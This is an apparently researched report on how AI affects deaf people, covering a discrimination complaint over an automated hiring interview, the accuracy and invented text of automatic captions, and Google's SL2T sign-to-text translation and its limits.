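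No ruling, settlement or lawsuit had become public by early December 2026. Public Justice, a legal organisation that also represents D.K., lists no outcome on its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*. The ACLU filed with both Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Part of the federal case now looks weaker because of a September 2025 EEOC policy of closing disparate-impact cases, which concern neutral practices that exclude one group more than others. *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), by the law firm Seyfarth, reports that the EEOC dismissed another worker's charge under this policy. That worker has sued the agency. D.K.'s federal race claim depends on disparate impact, but her claim that Intuit should have provided captions does not.

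Other cases and laws are mixed. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over another company's screening software, a judge ruled in June 2026 that one disability claim could proceed. The plaintiff alleges that the software treats employment gaps linked to medical leave as a sign of disability, but the ruling doesn't decide whether it does. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), Colorado has repealed an AI law that would have required employers to assess the risk of discrimination, and will mainly require notice and disclosure from January 2027. California now lets its agencies consider whether an employer tested for bias. That may encourage testing, but an employer could present a test on 20 deaf people as stronger evidence than it is.

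In October 2026 the ACLU (2026) asked California's civil rights agency to investigate another company, Criteria Corporation. The complaint mainly concerns a hiring test that asks applicants to match facial expressions to emotions, which the ACLU says closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism. It also covers Criteria's AI video interviews and proctoring tools.

### Remedies and their privacy cost

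Both Trewin and colleagues and Guo and colleagues want developers to include more disabled people in training and test data. Trewin and colleagues also suggest a method that works with very few people. Developers would identify in advance people whose data will look unusual, involve them in the design, write down what the system should do for each person, and check that it does. For example, developers could have several signers ask neutral questions and check that the software doesn't label any of them angry. This could find a fault that doesn't show up in the average, though it wouldn't give a reliable failure rate.

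More data will not cover everyone, so some people will still need an individual accommodation, which is a change to the process such as human captioning or extra time. Providing one requires no statistics, but the applicant has to disclose a disability and know whom to ask. Intuit's invitation to D.K. included an address for technical support but no information about accommodations. She knew how to ask because she already worked there, but an outside applicant might not have known. She was also afraid to ask Intuit to waive the HireVue interview in case it hurt her chances.

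Another remedy, which Trewin and colleagues argue for, is to let people opt out of having AI interpret them and to let staff override the system when it is unreliable for someone. But people discriminate too, as the experiment with cover letters showed, so a human interviewer may be no fairer. And if only disabled people opt out, opting out reveals a disability. Employers could reduce that problem by offering the choice to everyone without asking for a reason.

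People also need a way to contest a decision. Trewin and colleagues say they should be able to correct the data behind it, learn which factors mattered most, and dispute the result. They need this information soon enough to act on it. D.K. received her feedback six weeks after the rejection. When the ACLU filed the complaint, nearly five months after she had asked for her personnel file, Intuit had given her only a few documents from it. If an interview system scores transcripts, it could show applicants the text first and let them correct it, so that they don't lose the job over a misheard answer.

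The main objection to collecting more data is that information about disability can be used against people. Removing names gives disabled people less protection than others, because unusual details can identify them. Trewin and colleagues give the example of the only wheelchair user in a neighbourhood. A record of a Deaf Pawnee tax specialist in Colorado would probably identify D.K. to her former colleagues. Even a system built to help disabled people can be used against them. Trewin and colleagues think it may be acceptable to detect a stutter in order to switch to a more accurate speech recogniser, but using the same detector to assess a job applicant could be illegal.

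This is a strong objection to making every applicant declare their disabilities, but a weaker one to testing with paid volunteers who understand what they are revealing. A developer can use volunteers to find out whether its software understands deaf speech, without knowing which job applicants are deaf. But testing with volunteers can't show whether a particular employer rejects more deaf applicants than hearing ones. That requires disability data from the applicants themselves. An independent body could hold the data and give the employer only totals. But if only two deaf people applied and the totals showed that both were rejected, the employer might easily work out who they were.

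## Automatic captions: uneven errors that a deaf reader cannot hear

Some employers use speech recognition to score job interviews, but deaf people encounter it far more often as captions. Gallaudet University, an American university for deaf and hard-of-hearing students, helped develop Live Transcribe, a free Google app that shows nearby speech as text on a phone. The university says the app has been downloaded more than a billion times. Such apps caption many speakers accurately in a quiet room, but they are much less accurate with other speakers and in noisier places, and deaf readers often can't tell when the captions are wrong.

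### How errors get into captions

A captioning app records sound, passes it to a speech recogniser and displays the resulting words. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (2026) explains that older recognisers used three models in sequence: one matched the audio to speech sounds, another matched those sounds to written characters, and a third turned the characters into words and longer text. Modern recognisers do all of this in a single neural network. Both types combine the sound with patterns learned from other speech and text, and output the most probable sequence of words. When the sound is unclear, the learned patterns have more influence, so mistakes often fit the sentence.

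In 2005 the best speech recognisers got around 20–30% of words wrong. The best one now gets about 2% wrong when people read aloud and 5–12% wrong when they speak spontaneously.

These averages hide large differences between speakers. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition performance* (2026) reports a test of a recogniser called CrisperWhisper on about five minutes of speech from each of 13 people. The average WER was 9.88%, but individual rates ranged from 3.06% to 32.39%. Nine people had rates of 6–8.5% and three had rates above 14%, so nobody had a rate close to the average.

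Background noise is a common cause of errors. In *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, Aldholmi (2026) mixed Arabic sentences with the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser from OpenAI, got 94% of the words right when the speech was 10 decibels louder than the noise, and 55% when it was 10 decibels quieter. Ten people with hearing loss, listening without their hearing aids, dropped from 80% to 25%. So even poor captions might have given them more of the words than they could hear.

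Whisper also made different mistakes from listeners with normal hearing, who mostly left out words they had missed. It more often added words or substituted wrong ones. These errors can be harder for a reader to notice than a missing word, because a wrong word may look normal in the sentence. The study used Arabic, which most recognisers handle less well than English, so the exact figures may not apply to English captions.

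Echo and overlapping voices also make speech recognition harder. In one study that Aldholmi cites, echo alone raised Whisper's error rate by 2 to 16 percentage points, depending on the size of the model. When two people talk at once, captions may join part of one person's sentence to part of another's, or leave the reader unsure who said what.

Accents and dialects affect caption accuracy even in a quiet room. *A Comparative Analysis of Transcription Errors* (Scott, 2023) describes earlier research in which commercial speech recognisers made more errors for non-white Americans, particularly African Americans, and these errors were closely associated with features of pronunciation. A deaf employee may therefore find that captions are less accurate for some colleagues than for others.

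Automatic captions are less reliable for rare words because speech recognisers were trained on few examples of them. A drug name may appear as a more common word that sounds similar. The rare words in a conversation are often the ones the reader most needs, such as the name of a medicine, a street or a new colleague.

### Text invented during silence

Speech recognisers sometimes write words when nobody is speaking. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) found that one version of Whisper, large-v3, wrote words for 61.9% of 42 recordings of room noise without speech and for 97% of 600 music clips. Zolkepli explains that part of Whisper is a language model, which produces text that is likely to follow what came before. Clear speech keeps that text close to what the speaker said, but without it the model may write a stock phrase such as "thank you for watching".

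Published rates for this fault vary with the recordings and how researchers count. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40.3% for large-v3 on audio without speech, while Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.88% in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026). Caption apps can reduce the problem with a detector that passes on only audio that seems to contain speech, so results for the model alone may overstate how often users see it.

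Invented text also appears in transcripts of real conversations. Zolkepli describes a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from a research collection on aphasia, a language disorder that can cause long pauses. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful in some way, such as by describing violence. Whisper was more likely to invent words for speakers with longer pauses.

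Training a model to write nothing when no one is speaking can make it miss real speech. A Malay version of Whisper, whose training included audio without speech, wrote words for only 16.7% of Zolkepli's silent clips. But it recovered just 41.1% of phrases that someone had spoken, compared with 69.8% for the model it was based on. Zolkepli got better results by also training on recordings of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best resulting model wrote words for 2.4% of the silent clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, but it still wrote words for 47.8% of a set of real recordings without voices. Aparin and colleagues reduced their 86.88% rate to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal signals while it ran, with only a small loss of accuracy on speech.

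When an automatic caption appears in a silent room, a hearing person knows it is wrong, but a deaf person may think that somebody out of sight has spoken.

### What word error rate leaves out

Researchers calculate word error rate as

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of words substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words spoken. If a pharmacist says, "Do not take this medicine with alcohol or before driving," each error adds 10 percentage points to the word error rate, because the sentence has ten words.

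| Caption | Errors | WER | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not take medicine with alcohol or before driving | "this" deleted | 10% | Unchanged |
| Do take this medicine with alcohol or before driving | "not" deleted | 10% | Reversed |
| Don't take this medicine with alcohol or before driving | "do" replaced, "not" deleted | 20% | Unchanged |

The caption that reverses the advice by dropping "not" gets the same score as one that drops an unimportant word, and a better score than one that only shortens "do not" to "don't". Testers can stop "don't" from counting as an error by expanding contractions before they score the captions, but the missing "not" still counts the same as any other missing word.

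WER also cannot score a recording that contains no speech, because N is zero. Researchers have to measure text invented during silence separately.

In the rule for when to rely on a tool, e is the chance of a serious error. Word error rate (WER) is a poor estimate of e because a caption may have several wrong words but no serious error, or a single wrong word that makes it dangerous. Some newer measures account for each word's importance.

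### Captions in mock medical visits

Medical visits are a hard test for captions because they involve rare words and high stakes. Hughes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Role of Medical Caption Technology to Support Physician-Patient Communication*, tried live captions with ten deaf and hard-of-hearing adults who preferred to communicate in spoken English. The participants discussed back pain, headaches and high blood pressure with a mock doctor at a University of Michigan family medicine clinic. Two medical students took turns playing the doctor and wore surgical masks to prevent lip-reading. Two iPads, one facing each person, showed captions from Google's speech recogniser.

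Participants reported completely or somewhat trusting the captions in 26 of the 29 visits they rated (90%). They found it easy to watch the captions while talking in 90% of visits, found them not at all distracting in 86%, and were satisfied with them in 76%. One participant hadn't realised how much stress they usually felt at appointments. Another said that following a masked doctor without captions would have been extremely difficult.

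The researchers compared the captions of the doctors' speech with transcripts by professional human captioners. Word error rate (WER) ranged from 12.2% to 22.8% for individual visits. Across each participant's visits, WER was consistently higher with one medical student (14.4–16.7%) than with the other (12.7–13.7%). With only two speakers, nobody can tell whether this was due to their voices, their masks or what they said, but a real patient can't choose a doctor whose speech the software captions well.

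Hughes and colleagues write that an error rate of 10–20% is generally considered acceptable, but that discussions of medicines or treatment may need stricter standards. They found that the software, which had not been adapted to medical vocabulary, tended to get medical terms wrong. Because they measured accuracy by word error rate, they can't say how many errors would have mattered to a patient's health.

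The ratings don't show whether participants noticed the errors. One person "felt confident nothing important was missed", although her captions had about one error for every eight words. She may have been right, since many of the errors could have been trivial, but she couldn't easily judge because she depended on the captions to know what the doctor had said. Another participant said the captions "just worked", though one of her three visits had the highest error rate in the study. The researchers asked participants whether they trusted the captions, but reported no test of whether they understood the doctor's instructions.

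The visits were simulations, so a misunderstanding could not harm anyone, and participants may have trusted the captions more readily than they would have if the prescriptions had been their own. Most participants had used captions before. The study did not include people who mainly sign or who prefer not to use spoken English. The pilot gives good reason to test captions in real clinics, but it doesn't show that they are safe enough to replace a human captioner there.

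### Recognising deaf people's own speech

A captioning app may also have to transcribe a deaf person's speech for hearing people who aren't used to their voice. Many deaf people who speak can't fully hear their own voices. *Towards More Robust Speech Interactions for Deaf and Hard of Hearing Users* notes that they may lengthen vowels, leave out sounds or pause in unexpected places. Developers train most speech recognisers on hearing people's speech, so these patterns cause many errors.

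Early results were very poor. Glasser, Kushalnagar and Kushalnagar (2017), in *Feasibility of Using Automatic Speech Recognition*, found a word error rate of about 78% for deaf speakers, compared with 18% for five hearing speakers. The rate was 53% even for the deaf speakers who were easiest to understand. The researchers recorded the hearing speakers on a phone in a noisy laboratory, so the difference would probably have been larger in equal conditions.

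Newer systems do better, mainly for people whose speech is already clear. Zhao, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Automatic Speech Recognition System Performance*, tested recognisers from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI on recordings of 24 deaf and hard-of-hearing people and nine hearing people. These are the average rates across the four systems:

| Speakers | WER |
|---|---|
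| Hearing | 5.0% |
| All deaf and hard-of-hearing | 52.6% |
| Speech easy to understand | 9.5% |
| Speech moderately easy to understand | 46.6% |
| Speech hard to understand | 85.9% |
| Mainly speak | 19.7% |
| Speak and sign | 51.5% |
| Mainly sign | 70.2% |

The error rate was 80.5% for people who had lost their hearing before learning to talk and 37.1% for those who lost it later. Each group included only some of the 24 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences between the extremes are very large.

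A more recent paper, *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants*, reports better results with short commands. Twenty people were asked to carry out ten tasks by speaking to Amazon's Alexa, such as changing the colour of a light. Alexa made no recognition errors for ten of them, had error rates from 0.61% to 30.91% for eight, and recognised nothing the other two said. Commands are probably easier to recognise than conversation because people ask a smart speaker for a limited range of things. Everyone in the study also used speech in daily life or was interested in using it with a voice assistant.

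Some participants were surprised that Alexa understood them. One had always avoided voice-controlled devices and was now thinking of buying one. Another realised that they might "have been doing this all along". Their caution may once have been sensible, but it had kept them from trying something that now worked. Alexa did not understand another participant, though hearing colleagues in a government job had.

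Recognisers can also adapt to an individual. *EvolveCaptions* (Wu and Jain, 2025) tested a system that learns from its mistakes during use. Twelve deaf and hard-of-hearing people read scripts aloud while a hearing partner corrected the captions. The system then generated short sentences containing the words it had got wrong, the speaker recorded them, and the researchers retrained the recogniser on the recordings. After four rounds, the median WER dropped from 49.5% to 34.5%, and everyone's captions improved. The speakers recorded a median of less than five minutes of speech.

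About a third of the words were still wrong. Wu and Jain used a small version of Whisper that they could retrain in under a minute, and a larger model might have started with fewer errors. Hearing partners also made an average of 72 corrections or marks in each session, and one deaf participant called the recording "tiring". Others said they would do it for work meetings, where a mistake could matter, but were less willing to for casual conversations.

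Training on many people with similar difficulties would spare each user some of that work. The Speech Accessibility Project, based at the University of Illinois, collects recordings from people whose speech most recognisers handle badly. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, retrained a public recogniser on about 950 hours of these recordings. They measured errors by character rather than by word. For the speakers whom an ordinary recogniser transcribed least accurately, retraining cut the error rate on new sentences from 51.9% to 30.6%. For those it transcribed most accurately, the rate fell from 2.4% to 1.9%. The first group improved most, but its error rate after retraining was still 16 times that of the second.

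Nguyen and colleagues also found that testing such a system on sentences used in training can make it look better than it is. For people whose voices were not in the training data, the error rate was 2.58% on sentences other people had read during training but 6.42% on new sentences, which make up most of a conversation.

Their recordings came from people with Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or a stroke, so the results may not apply to deaf speech. In May 2026 the Speech Accessibility Project (2026) announced that it was recruiting deaf and hard-of-hearing adults in the United States, through Gallaudet University, to record their speech.

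Deaf people can at least check captions of their own speech, because they know what they meant to say. This helps only if they see the text in time to correct it. In a meeting, they may be watching an interpreter or a colleague's face instead, and an applicant in an automated interview may never see the transcript.

### Checking captions without hearing the speech

Captions of other people's speech are harder to check. A hearing person who sees a wrong word has usually heard the right one and can ignore the mistake. A deaf reader has to check the captions against the context, the speaker's lips or another record of the speech.

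Context helps readers catch caption errors mainly when the caption makes no sense. Someone who reads "Do take this medicine with alcohol" may well suspect an error. But if a doctor says "fifty milligrams" and the caption says "fifteen", a deaf reader can't detect the error from the sentence. Because speech recognisers favour words that fit the context, many of their errors will be plausible.

Lipreading gives limited help. Loizides, Basson and colleagues (2020) report in *Breaking Boundaries with Live Transcribe* that only about 30% of speech is visible on the face and lips. A person also can't look at the speaker's mouth while reading a phone on the table, and masks hide the mouth completely.

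A second source can help a deaf reader check automatic captions. One man with a cochlear implant reads a human captioner's text on his computer and the Live Transcribe app on his phone. The app is faster, but he considers the human more accurate when people have strong accents. Christian Vogler, who directs Gallaudet's Technology Access Program, says captions are also useful as a backup when an interpreter is present, or as a way to check the interpreter's accuracy.

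Agreement between two captioning apps is weaker evidence that a caption is correct than agreement between an app and a human captioner, because both apps may make the same mistakes. Developers have trained several other speech recognisers on transcripts produced by Whisper. They try to remove invented text from the transcripts first, but Zolkepli argues that the new models still inherit Whisper's tendency to invent it.

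The speaker can also help correct errors. Loizides and colleagues, several of whom worked on Live Transcribe at Google, describe a deaf patient using the app at a clinic during the COVID-19 pandemic. Protective equipment muffled the staff's voices, and the captions were garbled at first. The patient then held the phone close to a worker, who could read the captions and correct herself. This is one success story from people with an interest in the app, but the method is simple and needs no new technology. It only works if the speaker is willing to look at the screen and has time.

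All these methods increase d, the chance of noticing a serious error. They also take effort, so it makes sense to save them for the words that matter most. A patient might rely on captions for most of a visit but ask the doctor to write down the medicine's name and dose.

### Marking doubtful words

Most speech recognisers calculate a confidence score for each word, so an app could help readers by marking the words that are likely to be wrong, for example by underlining them. *Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Perspectives on Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition* (Berke, Caulfield and Huenerfauth, 2017) compared several ways of doing this in captions for one-to-one meetings, in two studies with 21 and 107 deaf and hard-of-hearing people.

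Experiments with captions that mark how likely words are to be correct have had mixed results. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) reviews the earlier research. Users were very interested in the idea, but when they tried it, they found the marks neither useful nor disruptive, and some preferred plain captions afterwards. In one study, highlighting words that were probably correct improved readers' comprehension and confidence, though greater confidence is only an advantage if the marks are accurate. Other research found no significant benefit from coloured text.

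Kuhn and colleagues tested the accuracy of the confidence scores that nine current speech recognisers give to words, using 90 three-minute English recordings. In most of the systems, about half of the words with low scores were correct, and about half of the wrong words had high scores. For Whisper, 48% of the words with low scores were wrong, and 54% of the errors had low scores.

Suppose 1,000 words of captions include 80 wrong ones. With Whisper's figures, the app would mark about 90 words, of which 43 would be wrong and 47 right. The other 37 wrong words would be left unmarked. The unmarked words would be more reliable than the text as a whole, with about 4% wrong compared with 8%, but a reader who took them to be correct would still be misled about once every 25 words.

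A live app would probably do worse, because it has to set its cut-off in advance, while the researchers chose the best one for each transcript after seeing the correct words. More importantly, an app can't underline a word that is missing from the caption, which could be the "not" in the pharmacist's warning. The nine systems dropped 7,489 words in all, or about nine in each three-minute transcript.

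Kuhn and colleagues also asked 36 people to correct German captions while listening to the speech. Without marks, participants removed 47% of the errors. They removed 48% when the software marked about 4% of the words, and 45% when it marked 13–21%. These differences were too small to be meaningful. But all 36 could hear, so the marks added little to what they could learn by listening. Deaf readers might benefit more because they have fewer other clues, but a mark doesn't show the right word, and they would have to interrupt the speaker to ask for it.

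Marks may still be worth offering as an option, particularly for names and numbers. Readers may assume that unmarked words are correct, so an app that uses marks should make clear that those words can also be wrong.

### How captions change the way hearing people speak

Captions affect speakers as well as readers. *Behavioral Changes in Speakers who are Automatically Captioned in Meetings* describes an experiment with 12 hearing and nine deaf or hard-of-hearing people at the National Technical Institute for the Deaf. They held discussions in groups of two or three, each including one deaf or hard-of-hearing person. In some discussions, they had no speech recognition and communicated however they liked, by lipreading, writing or gesture. In others, hearing participants spoke into an app that turned their words into chat messages. One version of the app italicized and underlined words that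 might be wrong.

Kafle and colleagues report that the hearing people spoke louder, faster and with non-standard articulation when captions were on. Speaking louder may help in a noisy room, but speaking faster gives the deaf person less time to read, and unusual articulation may cause errors in software trained on ordinary speech. A recogniser that does well on recordings of normal conversation could therefore do worse when people know it is captioning them. Kafle and colleagues recommend training and testing these systems on recordings of captioned conversations, and suggest designing captions that encourage people to speak more slowly and clearly.

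Hearing people may also lose habits that help their deaf friends. Loizides and colleagues describe a woman who had spent years choosing words that a deaf friend could lipread easily. Once they had Live Transcribe, she stopped thinking about her word choice. Conversation became more natural for her, and she could see from the screen when to repeat herself. But if the app fails, or her friend wants to check the captions by lipreading, her speech may be harder to read than it used to be.

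### Why people want captions they don't fully trust

Kafle and colleagues found that deaf and hard-of-hearing users wanted automatic captions despite the mistakes, but organisations that represent them have been more critical. According to *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), the National Association of the Deaf has reported significant problems with the accuracy, timing and completeness of captions. The paper also cites studies that found automatic captions too inaccurate to give these users full access to speech.

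Raja Kushalnagar, a computer scientist at Gallaudet, helped test Live Transcribe and now uses it in shops every day to read what sales staff are saying. He calls it "reliable, fast, and easy". He is also one of the researchers who reported in 2017 that speech-controlled devices were unusable for deaf people. Both positions are reasonable, because those devices have to understand the deaf user's speech, while the app transcribes the sales assistant's. The app is free and always available, and booking a human captioner to buy groceries would be impractical. The customer can check the till if the app gets a price wrong.

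Under the reliance rule, the same customer could still insist on a human captioner before agreeing to surgery, because an unnoticed error could do far more harm there. If the hospital can't provide one, the patient could use the app and ask for the risks and instructions in writing.

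## Sign language translation: what the systems can do and whom they fail

A Deaf person who wants to answer in ASL needs sign-to-text software rather than captions. Sign-to-text is harder than captioning because the software has to translate as well as recognise, and until 2026 it hardly existed outside research laboratories. Google's SL2T model now does it on phones, and works well when professional signers face the camera in good light. Its performance for everyone else is less certain, and a signer needs good English to catch its mistakes.

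### Why signing is hard to translate

A speech recogniser writes down words in the order they are spoken, but a signer's hands, face, head and body all express meaning at the same time. A headshake, for example, can make a statement negative without any change in what the hands do, so software that misses the headshake makes the same mistake as a caption that drops "not".

Signers also use the space around them. A woman telling a story might place her sister on the left and a doctor on the right, then move the sign for "ask" from left to right to show that the sister asked the doctor. The opposite movement means the doctor asked the sister. Software has to track who is where, sometimes for several sentences. Signers can also use a handshape to represent a type of thing, such as a vehicle, and move it the way the thing moved. Linguists call these handshapes classifiers. Translating one such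 movement into English may take a whole clause, and no dictionary could list every possible movement.

Signers fingerspell names and words that have no sign, making a handshape for each letter. They spell quickly, and the letters run together. Even people misread hands, as in the case Tanzer (2025) describes in *FLEURS-ASL*, where a native Deaf signer misread "6,500" as "2,500" because of the angle of another signer's fingers.

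Most sign languages have no widely used written form, so developers can't train a model on a large collection of written ASL, for example. They mostly use videos of signing with captions in a spoken language, and the captions don't always line up with the signing. Cutting the videos into sentences also causes problems, because a sentence may refer to people the signer assigned to points in space a minute earlier. Tanzer cites research that found such clips from How2Sign, a widely used ASL dataset, are often incomprehensible even to human signers.

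### Glosses and direct translation

Sign languages lack a written form, so for years researchers used glosses instead. A gloss is a written label for a sign, usually a word of the local spoken language in capital letters. In the simplest systems, one program recognises the signs and writes them as glosses, and a second turns the glosses into ordinary sentences.

Suppose a signer asks, "Did you see the doctor yesterday?" The glosses might be YESTERDAY YOU SEE DOCTOR. The signer used their eyebrows to mark the question, so unless the glosses also record this, the program that translates glosses into English will probably produce "You saw the doctor yesterday." Placement in space and classifiers are just as hard to record in a row of labels.

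Glosses help a model learn from a small amount of video because they identify which signs to look for. *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation* (2025) describes a gloss-based system that scored 29.03 and 25.52 on two popular tests using BLEU, which counts the runs of words that a translation shares with a reference text. But people have to write the glosses by hand, which is slow and expensive. The first test consists of German television weather forecasts that hearing interpreters signed live. Its vocabulary is narrow, so a system can do well on it and still be useless for a conversation about rent.

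Direct translation does not use glosses. The model learns from signing paired with whole sentences, so developers can use any captioned video of signing and don't need to choose a list of signs in advance. But this approach needs far more data, and until recently there wasn't enough.

### How SL2T works

SL2T translates directly. It runs in Gboard, Google's keyboard app, and in Live Transcribe. Yuan (2026), in *Here's how to use sign-to-text translation on Pixel 11*, tells users to add sign-to-text to the keyboard's toolbar and sign to the front camera, with one hand or both. The translation then takes four steps:

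1. Software on the phone, called MediaPipe Holistic, extracts pose landmarks from the signer's hands, face and body.
2. The phone sends the landmarks to Google's server and can discard the video, though the movements may still say something about who made them.
3. The model on the server turns the sequence of coordinates into English, and the text appears while the person is signing.
4. The user reads the English and sends it, corrects it or signs it again.

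Landmarks leave out irrelevant details such as the wallpaper and the signer's clothes, but they also leave out some things that matter to the message. Tanzer, who later worked on SL2T, called models of this kind fundamentally flawed because MediaPipe Holistic doesn't capture the tongue and can't handle people with unusual numbers or shapes of fingers. In ASL, "late" and "not yet" share a hand movement, and signers usually mark "not yet" by showing the tongue, often with a slight shake of the head. A model may work out the difference from the headshake or the context, but it has less information than a person watching.

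SL2T differs from earlier systems most in its training data. *YouTube-SL-25* (Tanzer and Zhang, 2024) presented what was then the largest collection of captioned signing, with just over 3,000 hours in more than 25 sign languages. SL2T learned from more than 100,000 hours in over 50 sign languages. About a quarter of that, some 25,000 hours, is ASL. If the rest were split equally among the other languages, each would have roughly 1,500 hours. Google DeepMind found that a model trained on many sign languages together did better than models trained on one, so languages with little video may gain from those with more. However, the released feature translates only from ASL to English.

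The tool is free, but people have to pay for a phone that can run it. In December 2026, Google extended the tool to more phones, but they need Android 17 and a set of AI features called Gemini Intelligence. The phones Schenck lists as having these features are all recent models: the Pixel 10, Samsung's Galaxy S26 and latest folding phones, and Motorola's Signature 27.

### A score of 70

Google DeepMind reports that SL2T scored 70 BLEURT on FLEURS-ASL, a test of translation from ASL into English. BLEURT automatically estimates how close a translation comes in meaning to a reference text. The score is hard to interpret on its own. The other scores below come from Tanzer.

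| Translator | BLEURT on FLEURS-ASL |
|---|---|
| SL2T (2026) | 70 |
| A native Deaf signer, on 40 clips | 64.6 |
| Tanzer's own model | 37.2 |
| GPT-4o (2024), on the same 40 clips | 32.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024), on the same 40 clips | 32.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024), on the same 40 clips | 20.6 |

The three general-purpose models at the bottom showed no real understanding of ASL, yet two of them scored 32, so a score of 70 doesn't mean that 70% of the sentences were right. SL2T is still far ahead of Tanzer's model, which had barely beaten systems that were guessing.

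SL2T also scored higher than the Deaf signer, but that is poor evidence that it understands ASL better than a Deaf person does. The human score comes from one person translating 40 sentences without seeing the rest of the article. BLEURT compares each translation with the original English, so a good translation can score lower if the meaning shifted slightly when the English was put into ASL. Tanzer thought the signer's translations looked good despite the score. The original sentences also come from Wikipedia, so a language model may have been trained on some of them.

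The test also isn't much like everyday phone use. Five Certified Deaf Interpreters, deaf or hard-of-hearing professionals with native or near-native fluency, spent five to six hours preparing each hour of signing. They recorded it in professional settings against clean backgrounds. The sentences are mostly in the third person, and there are no conversations. A phone user might instead be in a dim kitchen, holding the phone in one hand while telling a plumber what has gone wrong.

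Google DeepMind accepts that a benchmark can't guarantee usefulness. Its team also worked on reducing delays, on stopping the model from producing text when nobody is signing, and on one-handed signing, but its announcement gives no figures for any of these. *Pixel 11's sign language translation feature looks seriously useful in real-world demo* (Keverenge, 2026) provides some evidence from outside the company that the feature works. It describes a Reddit video of the feature keeping up with somebody signing to a phone, but one video can't show how often the feature fails.

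A convincing English sentence is also weak evidence of an accurate translation. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) tested six leading sign translation models and found that they kept substantial BLEU scores even when the signing was badly corrupted. The models had learned which English words tend to go together and could earn points by predicting them, including words such as "the" and "for" that the signing often doesn't contain. The paper's results don't cover BLEURT scores on FLEURS-ASL, but any translator with a strong language model can fill a gap with something that sounds right.

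### Where SL2T goes wrong

Google DeepMind names five sources of error: rare signs, rapid fingerspelling, passive constructions, classifiers, and tense when the context doesn't make it clear. The sentence about the bird that "eats grey" contains several of these. SL2T misread the fingerspelled "prey", changed "walked" to "walks", and omitted the bird's claws.

The missing claw is a harmless error, but signers also fingerspell surnames, streets and many drug names, so the errors fall on some of the same words that automatic captions get wrong. In another example, SL2T correctly gave Rarotonga and Aitutaki as the main Cook Islands. That is impressive, though once a model has recognised "Cook Islands", it could almost predict those names from general geographical information, which would not help it with the name of a patient's landlord.

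Mistakes of tense can matter a good deal. ASL usually sets the time once, with a sign such as "yesterday", and doesn't change the verb. In Google DeepMind's example, the translation changed games that "kicked off" in the morning to games that "start" in the morning. If a patient signs that she took blood thinners and the phone translates this as "takes", a doctor may treat her as though she still takes them.

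### Low stakes, and who can check the English

Google and a committee of Deaf organisations and experts wrote a joint impact report on SL2T's abilities and limits for the release. The restriction the press reported, in Glenn's headline, was that the feature is for low-stakes use. Besides web searches and messages, Google DeepMind suggests using the feature to draft documents, give instructions to the Gemini assistant, and reply in a conversation through Live Transcribe.

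Conversation is the hardest of these uses to keep low-stakes. Someone who uses the app to translate a reply in a bakery will also have it with them in an emergency department, so the limit works only if both people in the conversation know about it. The feature also does only half of an interpreter's job, because it shows the hearing person's answer as English captions, not in ASL.

When a system translates signing into a written message, the main safeguard is that the user can check the draft before sending it, but this depends on reading English well. A signer for whom English is a difficult second language may see all the right nouns and send the message without noticing "I take" where she meant "I took", an error a fluent reader would catch.

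Under the reliance rule, a translation tool can be worth using for one person and not for another. Suppose each is sending a message to a pharmacist, one translation in 20 contains a serious error (e = 0.05), an unnoticed error does 50 units of harm, and there is no loss of privacy. These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented. A Deaf woman who writes English easily gains only a little over typing, say B = 1, but catches nine errors in ten. Her expected gain is 0.95 and her expected loss is 0.05 × 0.1 × 50 = 0.25, so she should use the tool. A man who finds English hard gains twice as much from it but catches only one error in five. His expected gain is 1.9 and his expected loss is 0.05 × 0.8 × 50 = 2.0, so he should not use it, even though he needs the translation more than she does.

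Many Deaf people are not in his position. Desai, De Meulder and colleagues (2024), in *Systemic Biases in Sign Language AI Research*, criticise papers that portray deaf people as largely lacking fluency in written languages, when many signers read and write at least one. Someone with excellent English may still prefer to sign. Keverenge says signing is many Deaf people's natural way of communicating, not a slow substitute for typing, and Google's testers said they found it faster and more natural. For signers who read English well, checking the draft works as intended.

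For the others, developers could have the system translate the English back into ASL for the user to check. That would need a good signing avatar, and avatars have problems of their own.

### Whose signing the models learn

A model learns the signing in its training data, and for a long time much of that came from hearing people. Desai and colleagues, all five of them deaf or hard of hearing, reviewed 101 papers on sign language AI from 2021 to 2023. Of the 43 public datasets they found, 16 used only deaf and hard-of-hearing signers, and for 12 the creators didn't state who the signers were. The three that used only interpreters were long-standing benchmarks taken from television and other broadcasts, and 41 of the 60 papers on continuous signing used them.

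Most interpreters are hearing, and live interpreters have to keep pace with a speaker, so their signing can differ from the way Deaf people sign to each other. Desai and colleagues cite cases in which Deaf viewers had trouble following the interpreters in broadcasts that researchers used as training data. If software learns from such signing, Deaf users may have to change how they sign to use it.

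Linguists at Gallaudet University also warn against other shortcuts. They argue that developers will get a biased dataset and poor output if they copy videos from an online ASL dictionary, record a hearing learner or hire an interpreter to sign prepared sentences.

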